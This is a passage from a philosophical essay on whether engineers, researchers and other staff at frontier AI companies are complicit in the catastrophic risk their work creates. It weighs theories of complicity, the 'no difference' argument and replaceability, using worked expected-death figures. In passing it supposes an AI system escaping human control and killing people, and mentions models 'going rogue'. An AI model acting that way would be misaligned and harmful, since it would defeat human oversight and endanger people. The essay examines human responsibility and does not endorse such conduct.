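*On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), by Lepora, who works for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Goodin, sets a low threshold for complicity. Knowingly contributing to a wrong is enough, even if the accomplice doesn't share the wrongdoer's aims or join in a common project. A potential contribution can also count, such as supplying a spare crowbar for a burglary. The book is partly concerned with aid workers who can't feed refugees without also feeding the militias that control the camps.

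They then assess how much blame an accomplice deserves. Joseph Reagle, in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives their formula as:

CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

CB is the accomplice's blameworthiness, leaving aside any justification.

BF is how bad the principal wrong is, not how blameworthy the person who commits it is. In an example from Lepora and Goodin's book, Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots another woman, and Jim shoots her. Jim has done the worse thing, but Sam is more to blame because Jim acted under duress. So if AI executives do something terrible with the best of intentions, those intentions don't reduce the blame their staff deserve for helping.

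RF is the accomplice's responsibility for the contribution. It depends on whether they acted voluntarily, knew they were contributing, and knew that what they were contributing to was wrong. Knowledge includes whatever they could and should have found out. If any of the three conditions fails completely, RF is zero and so is the blame. A bank clerk who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery and is complicit in it, but isn't to blame.

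CF measures the accomplice's contribution to the wrong. It is larger if the contribution was central, and largest if the wrong couldn't have happened without it. Someone who smuggles a rifle past security for an assassin makes an essential contribution, while a back-up assassin who never fires makes only a potentially essential one. CF also depends on when the accomplice contributed, how close the contribution was to the wrong, whether they could have reversed their contribution, whether they helped plan the wrong, and how readily they adapted to the wrongdoer's plan.

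SP is the extent to which the accomplice shares the wrongdoer's purposes. The formula adds SP instead of multiplying by it, so someone who shares none of those purposes can still be very blameworthy.

The condition that a contributor must know the principal wrong is wrong matters a great deal for AI developers. A developer who warns that AI could kill everyone knows that the work is dangerous, but may sincerely believe that it isn't wrong, perhaps because a less careful company would otherwise build the technology first. The phrase "knowingly contributes to a wrongful enterprise" in Premise 2 could mean knowing that the enterprise is wrongful or only knowing that one contributes to it. Lepora and Goodin's formula suggests a sensible compromise, in which a mistake about whether the work is wrong excuses developers only if they couldn't reasonably have been expected to know better.

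### Formal and material cooperation

Catholic theologians have argued about accomplices for centuries. In 1679 Pope Innocent XI condemned the opinion that a servant commits no grave sin by letting his master climb on his shoulders to reach a young woman's window and violate her, if the servant fears that his master will otherwise throw him out or give him angry looks. In the next century Alphonsus Liguori worked out the distinction that Catholics still use.

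Formal cooperation means helping while sharing the wrongdoer's bad intention, and it is always wrong. Material cooperation means helping without sharing that intention. It is immediate if the helper takes part in the wrongful act itself, which many theologians think is hardly ever permissible when the wrong is grave. Otherwise it is mediate, and may be closer to the act (proximate) or further from it (remote). Mediate cooperation can be permissible for a good enough reason, and a graver wrong or closer help requires a better one. The helper should also avoid scandal, which in theology means leading others into wrongdoing by example.

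*The Pope Says It's Impossible to Call AI 'Morally Neutral'* (Welch, 2026) reports that Pope Leo XIV urged AI developers in particular to show responsibility. If AI isn't morally neutral, an engineer can't say that she only makes a tool and that any wrong is up to the people who use it. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, his May 2026 letter to the Church on AI, Leo writes that AI systems have no moral conscience and don't "bear responsibility for consequences" (quoted in The Catholic Herald, 2026). People must therefore bear it, but these remarks don't tell an engineer whether her own cooperation is formal, immediate or remote. To work that out, she has to apply the older categories to her job.

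### Can anyone be complicit in a risk?

All these accounts need a principal wrong. In some disputes about AI it is easy to say what that would be. Radeljić (2026), in *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza*, accuses engineers and defence contractors of complicity in Israel's use of AI to select targets. Whether or not the accusation is fair, an army that bombs a target means to destroy it. Nobody at Anthropic or OpenAI means to bring about the catastrophe that their colleagues warn of. If an AI system escaped human control and killed people, there might be no murderer for the developers to have helped, since on Leo's view the system itself couldn't be one. (Misuse is simpler, because a terrorist who builds a weapon with a model's help is an ordinary principal.)

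The best answer is that the principal wrong is endangering people. According to premise 1, the company wrongs people by building the model the way it does, whether or not anyone dies. Suppose a friend hands a drunk man his car keys. Neither wants a crash, but the man endangers pedestrians by driving, and the friend has helped him do it. Under the Model Penal Code, a person who deliberately helps with dangerous conduct, and is reckless about whether it will kill, can be guilty of manslaughter as an accomplice if someone dies.

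One objection is that the danger is only a side effect of what developers do together. Kutz makes a similar point about pollution in *Problematic Accountability*, noting that motorists who damage the climate aren't intentionally taking part in a collective act of polluting, so his principle doesn't apply to them in the usual way. Lawson wants to hold the motorists accountable too, and therefore replaces Kutz's condition with a weaker one, that each person knowingly contributes to a harmful outcome of what they all do. That would cover AI developers, but also nearly everyone who has driven a car or paid for a chatbot.

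We don't need anything so broad for a single company. Its employees share a plan, a payroll and a release date, and they intentionally build the model together. If building it is wrong, they are intentionally taking part in a wrong, as the Dresden crews did, whether or not they would describe it that way. The comparison with motorists fits the industry as a whole better. Engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind aren't working on a common project, and the race between their companies, which is much of what makes AI dangerous, isn't something they do together. On Kutz's view, an engineer could be accountable for her own company's recklessness without being accountable for the race.

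Gardner's work suggests a more awkward objection. The hitman's customer is merely an accomplice because only the hitman kills. Endangering people doesn't seem to work like that. The friend who hands over the car keys endangers the pedestrians himself, rather than just helping the driver to endanger them. If so, a developer whose work makes a catastrophe more likely is a principal wrongdoer, and her wrong can be explained without complicity.

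The developer would then still be responsible for the extra risk that her own work creates, which might be minuscule, but not for all the risk that her company creates. (Whether minuscule shares matter is a separate problem.) However, she can be responsible both for the risk she adds and for taking part in the company's project. A getaway driver who speeds through a village, for example, endangers the villagers himself and also shares in the robbery.

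### Five people

Suppose that premise 1 is true of a certain frontier AI company, and that five people have all read its researchers' warnings. An engineer makes the company's training runs more efficient. A safety researcher tests its models for dangerous abilities and works on making the models easier to control. A recruiter persuades talented engineers to leave other jobs and join. A caterer, whose employer has a contract with the company, cooks lunch in its office. An academic who has never had any connection to the company publishes a training method that the company uses in every model. The table leaves aside any justification they might have.

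| | Kutz | Gardner | Lepora and Goodin | Catholic theology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training engineer | Complicit | Complicit if the company uses her work | Seriously to blame, perhaps as a co-principal | Immediate material cooperation |
| Safety researcher | Complicit if her work is part of building the model | Complicit if her work helps the company to go ahead | Depends on her contribution | Material cooperation, fairly close |
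| Recruiter | Complicit | Complicit through the people she hires | Considerably to blame | Mediate and fairly close |
| Caterer | Probably not complicit | Complicit in a trivial way, if at all | Hardly to blame | Remote |
| Academic | Not complicit | Complicit | To blame if he could have foreseen the use | Remote |

The engineer is the easiest case. She may even be more than an accomplice, since Reagle counts consultants who install a tracking database for an oppressive regime as co-principals in the oppression. It is less clear how a Catholic theologian should classify her, because even her bosses don't intend to endanger anyone, so she has no obviously bad intention to share. Formal cooperation, which the tradition always condemns, may therefore hardly exist in cases of recklessness, and she would instead be an immediate material cooperator.

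The engineers' freedom to make up their own minds doesn't excuse the recruiter, any more than the hitman's free choice excuses his customer. If she hires five excellent engineers, she may contribute more than any one of them. Her company judges her by whether the people she finds are good at building models, so she can't plausibly say that she only matches people with jobs, and that description of her work fails Pauer-Studer's test.

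The caterer could cook the same lunches for a law firm. Unlike Miriam's research, her work makes sense without the larger project, so Kutz can say that she isn't taking part in it. It is harder to clear her completely on the causal accounts, because companies provide good food partly to keep their engineers happy and at their desks. Suppose that wrongfully endangering eight billion people is a million times as bad as a burglary, and that her contribution is a ten-thousandth as large as that of a burglar's lookout. If neither shares the wrongdoers' purposes and they are equal in other respects, Lepora and Goodin's formula, taken literally, makes her a hundred times as blameworthy as the lookout. That can't be right, so either blame stops growing in proportion to the badness of the wrong, or we should ignore contributions as small as hers.

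The academic is the best test of whether knowing contribution is enough for complicity. Under Kutz's principle, he is not complicit, because he published his method for anyone to use and has no part in the company's project. Yet his method may have contributed more to the company's models than any engineer on its staff. He also can't unpublish it, whereas the caterer can stop cooking for the company. Reagle gives a similar example of a researcher who improves a facial recognition algorithm and so contributes to later harms, but may not be to blame for them.

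The academic's responsibility depends largely on when he published. In 2012 he could hardly have foreseen what frontier companies would do with a better training method. An academic who publishes one in 2026, having read the warnings, knows who will use it. He seems to bear some responsibility for knowingly contributing, even if he never takes part in the companies' work, and it would be strange if that responsibility began only when he became a consultant to one of them. His case therefore supports premise 2. Most of the developers whom the argument is meant to criticise both contribute and take part, so they would be complicit on Kutz's account as well as on Gardner's.

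The safety researcher is the hardest to judge, and the accounts differ on which facts about her matter. For Kutz, it matters how she fits into the project. If the company won't release a model until she has tested it, testing is a step in the release, and she does her part by carrying it out, even if she privately hopes every model will fail. Pauer-Studer's main example of someone in this sort of position is Konrad Morgen, a judge in the Nazi SS, whom she considers complicit because his professional role depended on the principles of the organisation he served. The comparison is extreme, since the SS set out to murder people and AI companies don't, but even in much milder cases, someone who enforces an organisation's rules from the inside can't easily claim to stand apart from it.

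Gardner would look instead at the effects of her work. If her results persuade the company to delay a dangerous model, it is hard to see how she has contributed to endangering anyone. If she makes models easier to control and the company therefore sells more of them and trains the next one sooner, she has contributed, whatever she hoped for. She may well do both in the same year. A theologian would add the risk of scandal, meaning that if she is widely admired, graduates may take her presence as a sign that working there is fine.

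A safety researcher at an AI company will probably say that the world is safer with her there. Even if she is right, Lepora and Goodin would call her complicit. They think an aid worker who supplies a warlord because people would otherwise starve may be choosing the lesser evil, but is still doing something wrong by helping him. Mellema holds that acting as an accomplice is always blameworthy, which would mean that no accomplice's contribution could be justified all things considered. That seems too strict, because we would hardly blame the aid worker who got the food through. But it is reasonable to expect the aid worker to know how much of the food went to the warlord, and the safety researcher should likewise be able to say how much her work helps the company build the next model.

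## Individual contribution: when thousands build and no one person is decisive

The first half of premise 3 is that a person who contributes to a wrong shares responsibility for it even if the contribution is tiny. Most contributions to frontier AI are tiny. A large company would train its next model with or without any given engineer, so an engineer there may reasonably wonder how she can be responsible for something she couldn't have stopped.

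### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Thompson (1980) named the problem of many hands when writing about governments. The same problem made it very difficult to blame any one person for the Therac-25 overdoses. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the whole organisation. Thompson thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility, and preferred to ask whether each official helped to cause the outcome and had enough knowledge and control to be blamed for it.

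Describing the outcome more precisely often helps identify who is responsible. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) notes that perhaps no one person caused all the environmental damage from the Gulf oil spill, but investigators may still be able to say who failed to take the usual safety precautions. He therefore criticises the official commission on the September 11 attacks for deciding not to blame individuals. One of its chairs later said that if the commission had criticised Condoleezza Rice, the New York Times would have written about nothing else. Asking who caused the risk of extinction from AI makes little sense, but somebody at each company decides how long to test a model before releasing it.

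Thompson admits that even after investigators have blamed everyone who deserves it, the faults they have found can seem far too small for the disaster. He proposes appointing independent and knowledgeable overseers beforehand to find and correct flaws in how the organisation works. If the overseers don't do this, everyone will know that they are to blame.

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that computing was making people less accountable, meaning less likely to come forward and answer for harm they were to blame for. One of her four reasons was that many people contribute to a system, which is known as the problem of many hands. The others were that programmers treated bugs as unavoidable, people blamed the computer, and software companies owned their products but disclaimed liability for them. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum et al., 2022)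 argues that machine learning has heightened these barriers. Developers often start from a model that another company trained, which adds to the number of people who contributed to the final system. Errors are also easier to excuse. If a system for detecting skin cancer is 94% accurate, its developers can say that any mistaken diagnosis was among the 6% they expected.

Singhal (2026) thinks, in *The Conscience Fallacy*, that much of the blame now falls on the model. When people say that a model has "gone rogue", they overlook the people who produced its data, ranked its answers and wrote its guiding principles. Singhal would hold these people accountable according to their knowledge, authority and ability to intervene. They may not expect to be held accountable. Widder and Nafus (2023) interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"*, and many saw questions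 about the harm their systems might do as outside their power or responsibility.

These barriers mostly make it hard for outsiders to find out who did what. An engineer thinking about her own job already knows what she did but is unsure whether it mattered.

### The no-difference argument

An AI developer might reason that her work can be wrong because of its effects only if things would go better without it. If she left, the company would build the same model, with the same dangers, so she concludes that her work isn't wrong because of its effects. The trouble is that each of her colleagues can make the same argument, as each bomber crew over Dresden could have.

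Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, imagines thousands of factories with chimneys so tall that nobody breathes in more than one molecule of poison from any one of them. One molecule more or less harms nobody, but people who breathe in enough of them become ill. Every owner can apparently say that cleaning up his factory wouldn't make anyone healthier. This ought to worry even consequentialists, who care about illness but seem unable to criticise anyone who causes it. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, finds the same pattern in everyday choices, such as whether to drive to work or buy a mass-produced T-shirt.

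### Beans and torturers

In 1975 the philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined 100 armed bandits raiding a village where 100 people are eating lunch. Each bandit steals one villager's bowl of beans. The next week the bandits have scruples about this, so each of them takes a single bean from each of the 100 bowls. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so the bandits leave with clear consciences, but they have eaten just as much and the villagers are as hungry as they were the week before.

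Glover concluded that a harm too small to notice is still a harm. If it takes 100 acts to make a noticeable difference, each act does a hundredth of the damage. He limited this principle to harms that come in degrees, such as hunger, and thought it didn't apply where there is a sharp threshold, as in an election. Extinction is all or nothing, but the risk of it comes in degrees. If each engineer makes a model slightly more capable, and each increase in capability makes a catastrophe slightly more likely, then Glover's principle applies to the engineers.

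In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined 1,000 torturers, each with his own victim. Each torturer turned a switch on a machine 1,000 times to increase his victim's pain. No single turn made a noticeable difference, but together they caused agony. Later, each torturer instead pressed a button that turned the switch once on all 1,000 machines. The victims suffered exactly as before, but no torturer made anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thought it absurd to conclude that the torturers had stopped doing wrong. On his view, an act that harms nobody by itself may be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

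This principle needs a limit, or we could add a passer-by whistling outside the prison to the set. Parfit's limit is that the people who together do the harm are the smallest group who could have prevented it by all acting differently. This works badly when a project has more people than it needs. If building a model takes 1,500 people and 2,000 are working on it, any 501 of them could stop it by leaving, and nothing determines which 501 are doing the harm. The least arbitrary answer is to include everyone, because each of them belongs to some group of 501 that could stop it.

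Kagan has a different worry about judging people as a group. Even if the 2,000 have a duty to stop, it isn't clear what one member should do when the others carry on.

### Small chances of a large effect

Kagan prefers to argue that individual acts can make a difference. In one of his examples, a butcher orders 25 more chickens whenever he has sold 25. Each customer has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 chickens, so on average buying one chicken causes one more chicken to suffer. Similarly, an engineer can't be sure that her company would succeed without her. Her work might be what gets a training method working before the money runs out, and with billions of lives at stake, even a tiny chance of that would matter.

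Parfit had already warned against ignoring tiny chances, using the example of nuclear reactor designers. Suppose each component has a one-in-a-million chance per day of failing and causing a catastrophe. If designers ignored chances that small, there would soon be a catastrophe, because there are many components, many reactors and many days.

In a 2011 reply, Nefsky objected that Kagan's argument doesn't cover every case. Butchers' batch orders create sharp thresholds, but pain has no obvious ones. Similarly, a heap of sand stops being a heap if you remove enough grains, but it seems wrong to say that any one grain made the difference. Even where there is a sharp threshold, a person may know that she is nowhere near it. The philosopher Mark Budolfson has pointed out that real supply chains contain slack, so one purchase may have much less than the average effect. A rich AI company with more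 engineers than it needs also has slack.

This objection is weaker for AI than for chickens, because an engineer's absence can matter without stopping the project. It might delay the model by an afternoon or leave it slightly less capable. If slower progress is safer, as many critics believe, then her work makes a very small difference. It could make none if the company had an equally good engineer sitting idle.

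### Helping without being needed

Nefsky herself argues that people can help without making a difference. She uses another of Parfit's examples, in which 10,000 men are suffering from thirst in the desert and 10,000 people nearby each have a pint of water to pour into a cart. One extra pint gives each man about one more drop, which he won't notice. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, argues that the pint can still help because some causal contributions make progress towards an outcome and others are superfluous. Her test is whether, when the person adds the pint, the men might still go thirsty partly because too few people gave water.

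As an example of an obviously superfluous contribution, she imagines a vending machine that charges four dollars for a granola bar and gives no change. Someone who puts in ten dollars to feed two starving hikers gets two bars, and the last two dollars help no one.

This test gives sensible results for engineers. If a project could still fail for lack of good work, an engineer who does good work contributes to it, even if the project later succeeds by a wide margin. She also has a reason to leave if enough of her colleagues might leave too. If none of them would consider leaving, her departure may be as useless as the last two dollars.

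Fanciullo objects to this view in *What Is the Point of Helping?*, and the title suggests the difficulty. If the thirsty men would feel exactly the same without the extra pint, it is hard to say what the donor achieves. That is a serious problem for someone deciding whether to give water away, but it matters less when we are deciding whom to blame. The friend who lent the burglar a crowbar was complicit even if the burglar could have managed without it.

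Nefsky doesn't think that taking part in a group can give people a reason to act if their act is useless. According to Kutz, you should add your pint of water because you would be doing your part to relieve the men's thirst. But if the pint is useless, it's odd to call pouring it in "doing your part". And if the point is to express solidarity, you could keep the water and hold up a banner instead. This is a good objection to Kutz's view as advice about what to do, but someone can accept it and still use his principle to decide who must answer for what a group has already done.

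### Sunday drivers

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong largely accepts the no-difference argument. In a 2005 essay on global warming, he asks whether it is wrong to drive a petrol-guzzling car on a sunny Sunday just for fun. He tests a series of moral principles and finds none that shows it is. He thinks the drive does no more harm than pouring a quart of water into a river that is already flooding. In his view, the duty to act falls on governments, and a driver can enjoy the outing while campaigning for a law against it. An engineer who builds AI while asking governments to slow it down is doing something similar.

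But another of his examples counts against her. Suppose it takes three people to push a car off a cliff with a passenger locked inside, and a sixth person joins five who are already pushing. Sinnott-Armstrong says the sixth person is still a cause of the passenger's death, partly because they intend harm and partly because pushing cars off cliffs is unusual, whereas driving isn't. AI engineers don't intend harm, but their work is very unusual, since hardly anyone builds frontier models. Their position is somewhere between the driver's and the pusher's, and it is closer to the pusher's if they believe the models endanger people.

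### Floridi: responsibility without fault

The philosopher Luciano Floridi goes to the opposite extreme from Sinnott-Armstrong. In a 2016 paper, he considers harms that arise from many small, morally neutral acts. Under his theory of distributed moral responsibility, everyone who causally contributed to such a harm is fully responsible by default, whatever they intended. One of his models is backpropagation, a method for training neural networks that traces an error back through the network and adjusts the parts that contributed to it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) similarly compares assigning responsibility in a society to working out which parts of a machine learning system to correct after a mistake.

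Floridi's kind of responsibility doesn't imply fault, just as nobody resents part of a neural network for an error. It is closer to strict liability, under which a company must pay for the damage its product does even if it took every precaution. The aim is to give everyone in a network of people a reason to prevent harm.

Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, apply the theory to developers of AI agents that break into computer systems to test their security. The user of such an agent would normally be mainly responsible for an attack, but Floridi's rule could make its developers fully responsible as well. Happe and colleagues doubt that this is always fair. Suppose a developer builds in the best safeguards available, and a user later replaces the underlying model with a more capable one that bypasses the safeguards in a way nobody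 could have anticipated. The developer helped cause the outcome and may still have duties because of it, but blaming them would mean judging them by knowledge nobody had at the time.

Floridi can accept much of this, because his default allows exceptions and doesn't imply blame. The exception is also of little use to a developer who has publicly predicted the harm. But his theory provides no way to distinguish the chief executive from the caterer, who would both start out fully responsible.

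### An example with 2,000 people

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2,000 interchangeable people are building a dangerous model, that any 1,500 of them could finish it, and that the company wouldn't replace anyone who left. Finishing the model would add one percentage point to the chance that all eight billion people will die, so in expectation the project kills 80 million people. How much of that expected harm is one engineer responsible for?

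The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern offer one possible answer in *Responsibility and Blame*. They define a person's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that person. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one supporter's vote became decisive, so each supporter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 to 5, every supporter is already decisive, so each one's degree is 1. In the AI project, 500 other people would have to leave before the engineer became decisive, so her degree of responsibility for its success is 1/501.

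| Method | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share | 40,000 expected deaths | What does each person get if we divide the harm evenly? |
| Difference made | None, since 1,999 people suffice | What would change if she alone left? |
| Chockler and Halpern | 1/501 | How close was she to being decisive? |
| Kutz | The whole project, with its 80 million expected deaths | What did she take part in? |

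An equal share would be useful if the 2,000 had to split the cost of compensation, but it is a poor guide to what anyone should do. In an example adapted from Parfit, four people standing on a platform are heavy enough to raise a lift containing 100 trapped miners. If a fifth joins them, her equal share is 20 lives. But if she could have saved ten other people elsewhere, she should have done that instead, because the miners didn't need her. As Kagan says, belonging to a group that brings about a bad result doesn't show that your own act has any effect.

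The answer of zero is correct if the engineer knows that exactly 1,500 people are needed and that nobody else will leave, but she is unlikely to know this. Suppose she thinks the number needed is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 2,000. Then there is a 1 in 2,000 chance that all 2,000 people are needed, and by leaving she would prevent 40,000 deaths in expectation, the same as her equal share. Even if she puts her chance of being decisive at one in a million, leaving would prevent 80 deaths in expectation. So the no-difference argument works only if she is extraordinarily confident that she isn't needed.

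The degrees don't add up to one, so 1/501 isn't her share of the harm. Multiplying 80 million deaths by 1/501 gives about 160,000 for each person, or 319 million altogether, which is four times as many as the project causes. The fraction also falls to 1/1,501 if the company hires another 1,000 people it doesn't need. That makes sense if the fraction measures how far she is from being decisive, but it would be a ridiculous measure of guilt, because the company could make its staff less guilty by overstaffing.

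Chockler and Halpern would agree that the number isn't a moral verdict. Their definitions deliberately ignore what people intended and what else they could have done. They also distinguish responsibility from blame, which depends on what a person believed beforehand. If ten marksmen shoot a prisoner and only one has a live bullet, but none of them knows which, that marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, while all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. An engineer who thinks that every number from 1 to 2,000 is equally likely to be needed has a degree of blame of about 1/245. Halpern (2014) adds in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* that what a person should have known may count too, as it does in Lepora and Goodin's account.

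Kutz's answer sounds the harshest because it makes each of the 2,000 accountable for the whole project. But it doesn't make them all equally to blame, just as it didn't for the Dresden crews. Nor does it multiply the number of deaths by 2,000, since many people can each be fully accountable for the same deaths, as two parents can each be fully responsible for feeding the same child.

The first half of premise 3 therefore survives, because a person may have a part in what the 2,000 do even if her departure would change nothing. But if she is right that the project doesn't need her, she has less reason to leave on her own. Real projects also contain people who aren't interchangeable. A chief executive who could cancel the training run makes a difference of 80 million expected deaths, and so does an engineer whose departure would lead 500 colleagues to leave too.

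## Replaceability: "If I don't build it, someone else will"

In the example of the 2,000 people, the company didn't replace anyone who left. Real AI companies would, usually from a long list of applicants. A developer can therefore argue that the project could go on without her, even if it needs somebody in her job. According to the second half of premise 3, she shares responsibility anyway.

### George the chemist

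Bernard Williams discusses the best-known case of this kind in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, and his wife has to support the family, which is bad for their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on regardless, and that the job will otherwise go to a rival with no scruples, who would push the research along faster. He made the offer partly because of the rival's zeal.

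Utilitarians, who think the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall, have to say that George should obviously take the job, because his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams thinks they are wrong, and he traces the mistake to an idea he calls negative responsibility. According to this idea, if I knowingly fail to prevent a worse outcome, I am responsible for it, even if someone else brings it about. What George ought to do then depends partly on his rival's plans, and if the rival were lazy, it might be fine for George to refuse.

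Williams uses "integrity" to mean the connection between people's actions and their deepest commitments, which has little to do with honesty. People take some projects, such as a cause or a hatred of cruelty, seriously "at the deepest level", and their actions are their own partly because they come from these commitments. Utilitarianism requires George to treat his opposition to chemical weapons as one satisfaction among many, and to give it up whenever doing so would produce a better total, given other people's projects. Williams thinks this cuts George off from his own actions, and so attacks his integrity in the most literal sense.

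Utilitarians might reply that George would feel terrible in the job, and that they can count his misery against taking it. Williams rejects this reply. If taking the job really is best, then George's guilt is irrational by utilitarian standards, and he should try to get rid of it. But George regards the guilt as a sign that the work is wrong.

Williams doesn't think people should always refuse. In a companion case, an army captain in South America is about to have twenty captives shot, but offers to free nineteen of them if a visiting botanist will shoot the other one. The captives beg him to accept. Williams thinks the botanist should probably do it, though he denies that this is obvious.

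Some AI developers are in much the same position as George. They think nobody should be building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) yet, but they help to build it because others would do so anyway. But many of their colleagues love the work and have no commitment against it. Integrity gives these colleagues no reason to leave, and if building AI is central to their lives, it might even give them a reason to stay. This seems odd, because people who might die in a catastrophe have the same complaint against both kinds of developer.

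### MacAskill's defence of controversial jobs

The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, thinks replaceability can make a job with harmful effects the better choice. His *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013) argues that it is often better to take a well-paid but morally controversial job and give away much of the salary than to take a harmless job that pays less.

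MacAskill's main example is Sophie, who could become an engineer at a petrochemical company and donate part of her pay. If she turned the job down, somebody else would do it, and the company would emit about as much carbon dioxide. Carbon dioxide harms everyone a little, wherever it comes from. So as long as Sophie causes no more emissions than her replacement would have, nobody is worse off because she took the job, and the people who benefit from her donations are better off. He thinks that if the worst-off victims of climate change understood the situation, they would ask her to take the job.

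The argument is harder to make if Sophie changes who gets hurt by taking the job. If she speculates on the price of wheat, she will make different trades from her replacement, so she will harm some poor people who would otherwise have been unharmed. MacAskill thinks this can still be acceptable, because she doesn't intend the harm. If she does less damage than her replacement, she is like someone who diverts a runaway train from five people towards one. If she does as much damage or more, her donations have to do far more good than her trades do harm.

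MacAskill grants that Williams may be right about George, but he thinks most people choosing a career aren't like George. Many graduates have no deep commitment against working in oil or finance. Others have misunderstood their own commitments. If an environmentalist hates oil companies only because she cares about the climate, and could do more for the climate by working for one and funding campaigns, integrity requires her to change her mind about the job. Friedrich Engels hated working for a capitalist firm, but his salary paid for Karl Marx's research, and MacAskill thinks he showed more integrity by staying than he would have by leaving.

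Frontier AI fits the petrochemical example well, since extinction would harm everyone, whichever engineer had helped to cause it. But MacAskill's argument works only if the developer does no more harm than her replacement would, or does enough good to make up for the difference. An excellent engineer who spends her salary on a house meets neither condition. MacAskill also praises Oskar Schindler, who is an even worse model for her. Schindler saved 1,200 Jews by running factories for the Nazis, and he deliberately ran them inefficiently, whereas most AI developers are trying to do their jobs well. MacAskill excludes careers he calls reprehensible, such as hit man or concentration camp guard. He doesn't discuss jobs that might contribute to killing everyone, and it isn't clear whether he would exclude them too.

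### Would a replacement do the same work?

In *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), 80,000 Hours admits that it had sometimes suggested that a person's direct impact is typically near zero, and had used this as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs. It apologises for not correcting the mistake sooner. Replaceability shows only that a person makes less difference than she appears to, and the harm she adds can still be large.

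Even 5% of a large harm can be a lot of harm. In the example of the 2,000 people, an engineer who had no idea how many of them the project needed would prevent 40,000 deaths in expectation by leaving. If the company immediately found a substitute who did 95% of the same work, she would still prevent 5% of those deaths, or 2,000. That is far fewer, but very few people ever get the chance to save 2,000 lives. The result also depends on who the substitute is and when they start.

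| What happens if she leaves | Effect on expected deaths |
|---|---|
| Nobody replaces her | 40,000 fewer |
| A substitute starts at once and does 95% of her work | 2,000 fewer |
| The same substitute starts three months into a two-year project | 6,750 fewer |
| A substitute starts at once and does 95% of her work, but is careless enough to make it 10% more dangerous | 1,800 more |

In its guide to frontier AI companies, 80,000 Hours gives reasons to think that developers are harder to replace than they suppose. The companies presumably choose the best candidate. They also pay high salaries and hire rapidly, which suggests that they are short of talented people. If so, an extra engineer means more work gets done.

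The effect of taking a job also depends on what the runner-up does next. If our engineer joins Anthropic, the runner-up may well go to OpenAI, in which case she has added nearly a whole engineer to the industry, even though Anthropic could easily have filled the post without her. If she leaves and Anthropic hires her replacement from Google DeepMind, that company then has a vacancy. The chain ends when some company hires a person from outside the field or fails to fill a job. For someone worried about the whole race, the relevant comparison is with the person at the end of the chain, who may be much worse at the work than the runner-up.

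The replacement might also be a machine. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. This probably makes engineers who mostly write code easier to replace. It could make the people who decide which experiments to run harder to replace, since each now directs much more work.

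The last row of the table describes the most serious problem for anyone who tells developers to leave. A LessWrong post, *Do you work at an AI lab?*, urged readers who work at one to quit that day and supplied a resignation letter. One commenter put the chance that AI will kill everyone at over 50% but still disagreed. The commenter argued that a replacement would be almost as good at the research and care far less about the risk, and that it would be better to stay and be ready for the day when many employees together demanded a pause.

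With the numbers above, this argument succeeds if the substitute makes the work at least 5.3% more dangerous. But a worried engineer who trains the same model in the same way as an indifferent one doesn't make the work any safer, except perhaps by influencing decisions in meetings. The commenter's plan also depends on collective action eventually happening, which it won't if everyone is waiting for it.

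The discussion then turned to strikes and unions. The commenter thought a strike now would only get people fired, but one in a year or two might achieve something. The reply was that firing expensive AI researchers for demanding safety would look terrible in the press. Somebody else liked the idea of a union but feared it would put salaries ahead of survival. Strikes are an old answer to replaceability, because a company that can replace one engineer in three months can't replace 500 that quickly.

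### Doing it yourself

80,000 Hours thinks there is a strong common-sense case against doing harmful work yourself, even if your replacement would be just as good and careful and could start tomorrow. If a hitman is about to shoot someone, it is still wrong for you to shoot the victim a moment earlier. The victim would lose almost nothing, but the act is wrong because you would be the one who killed him.

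Andrew Fastow, who served six years in prison for helping to hide the losses of the energy company Enron, seems to agree. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) quotes him as saying that if he had refused, Enron would just have found another chief financial officer, "but that doesn't excuse it". He compared the excuse to defending a murder on the grounds that someone else would have committed it.

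The AI developer isn't shooting anyone, so her case is less stark. But the friend who lent the burglar a crowbar would still be complicit even if another friend had been ready to lend one. The second half of premise 3 still holds, at least if complicity doesn't depend on making a difference. Replaceability may still reduce the blame. On Lepora and Goodin's account, an engineer the company could never have replaced would be more to blame than one it could replace in a week.

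By 2017 MacAskill had become more cautious. He co-wrote 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, which advises against seriously harmful careers in the vast majority of cases, even for people who expect to do more good overall and think somebody would replace them. Taking such a job may damage their character and reputation, and it makes the work look acceptable to others who won't try to do any good with it. Williams thought George was too obscure for the precedent he set to matter much, which isn't true of a famous AI researcher.

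### Companies that race because others would

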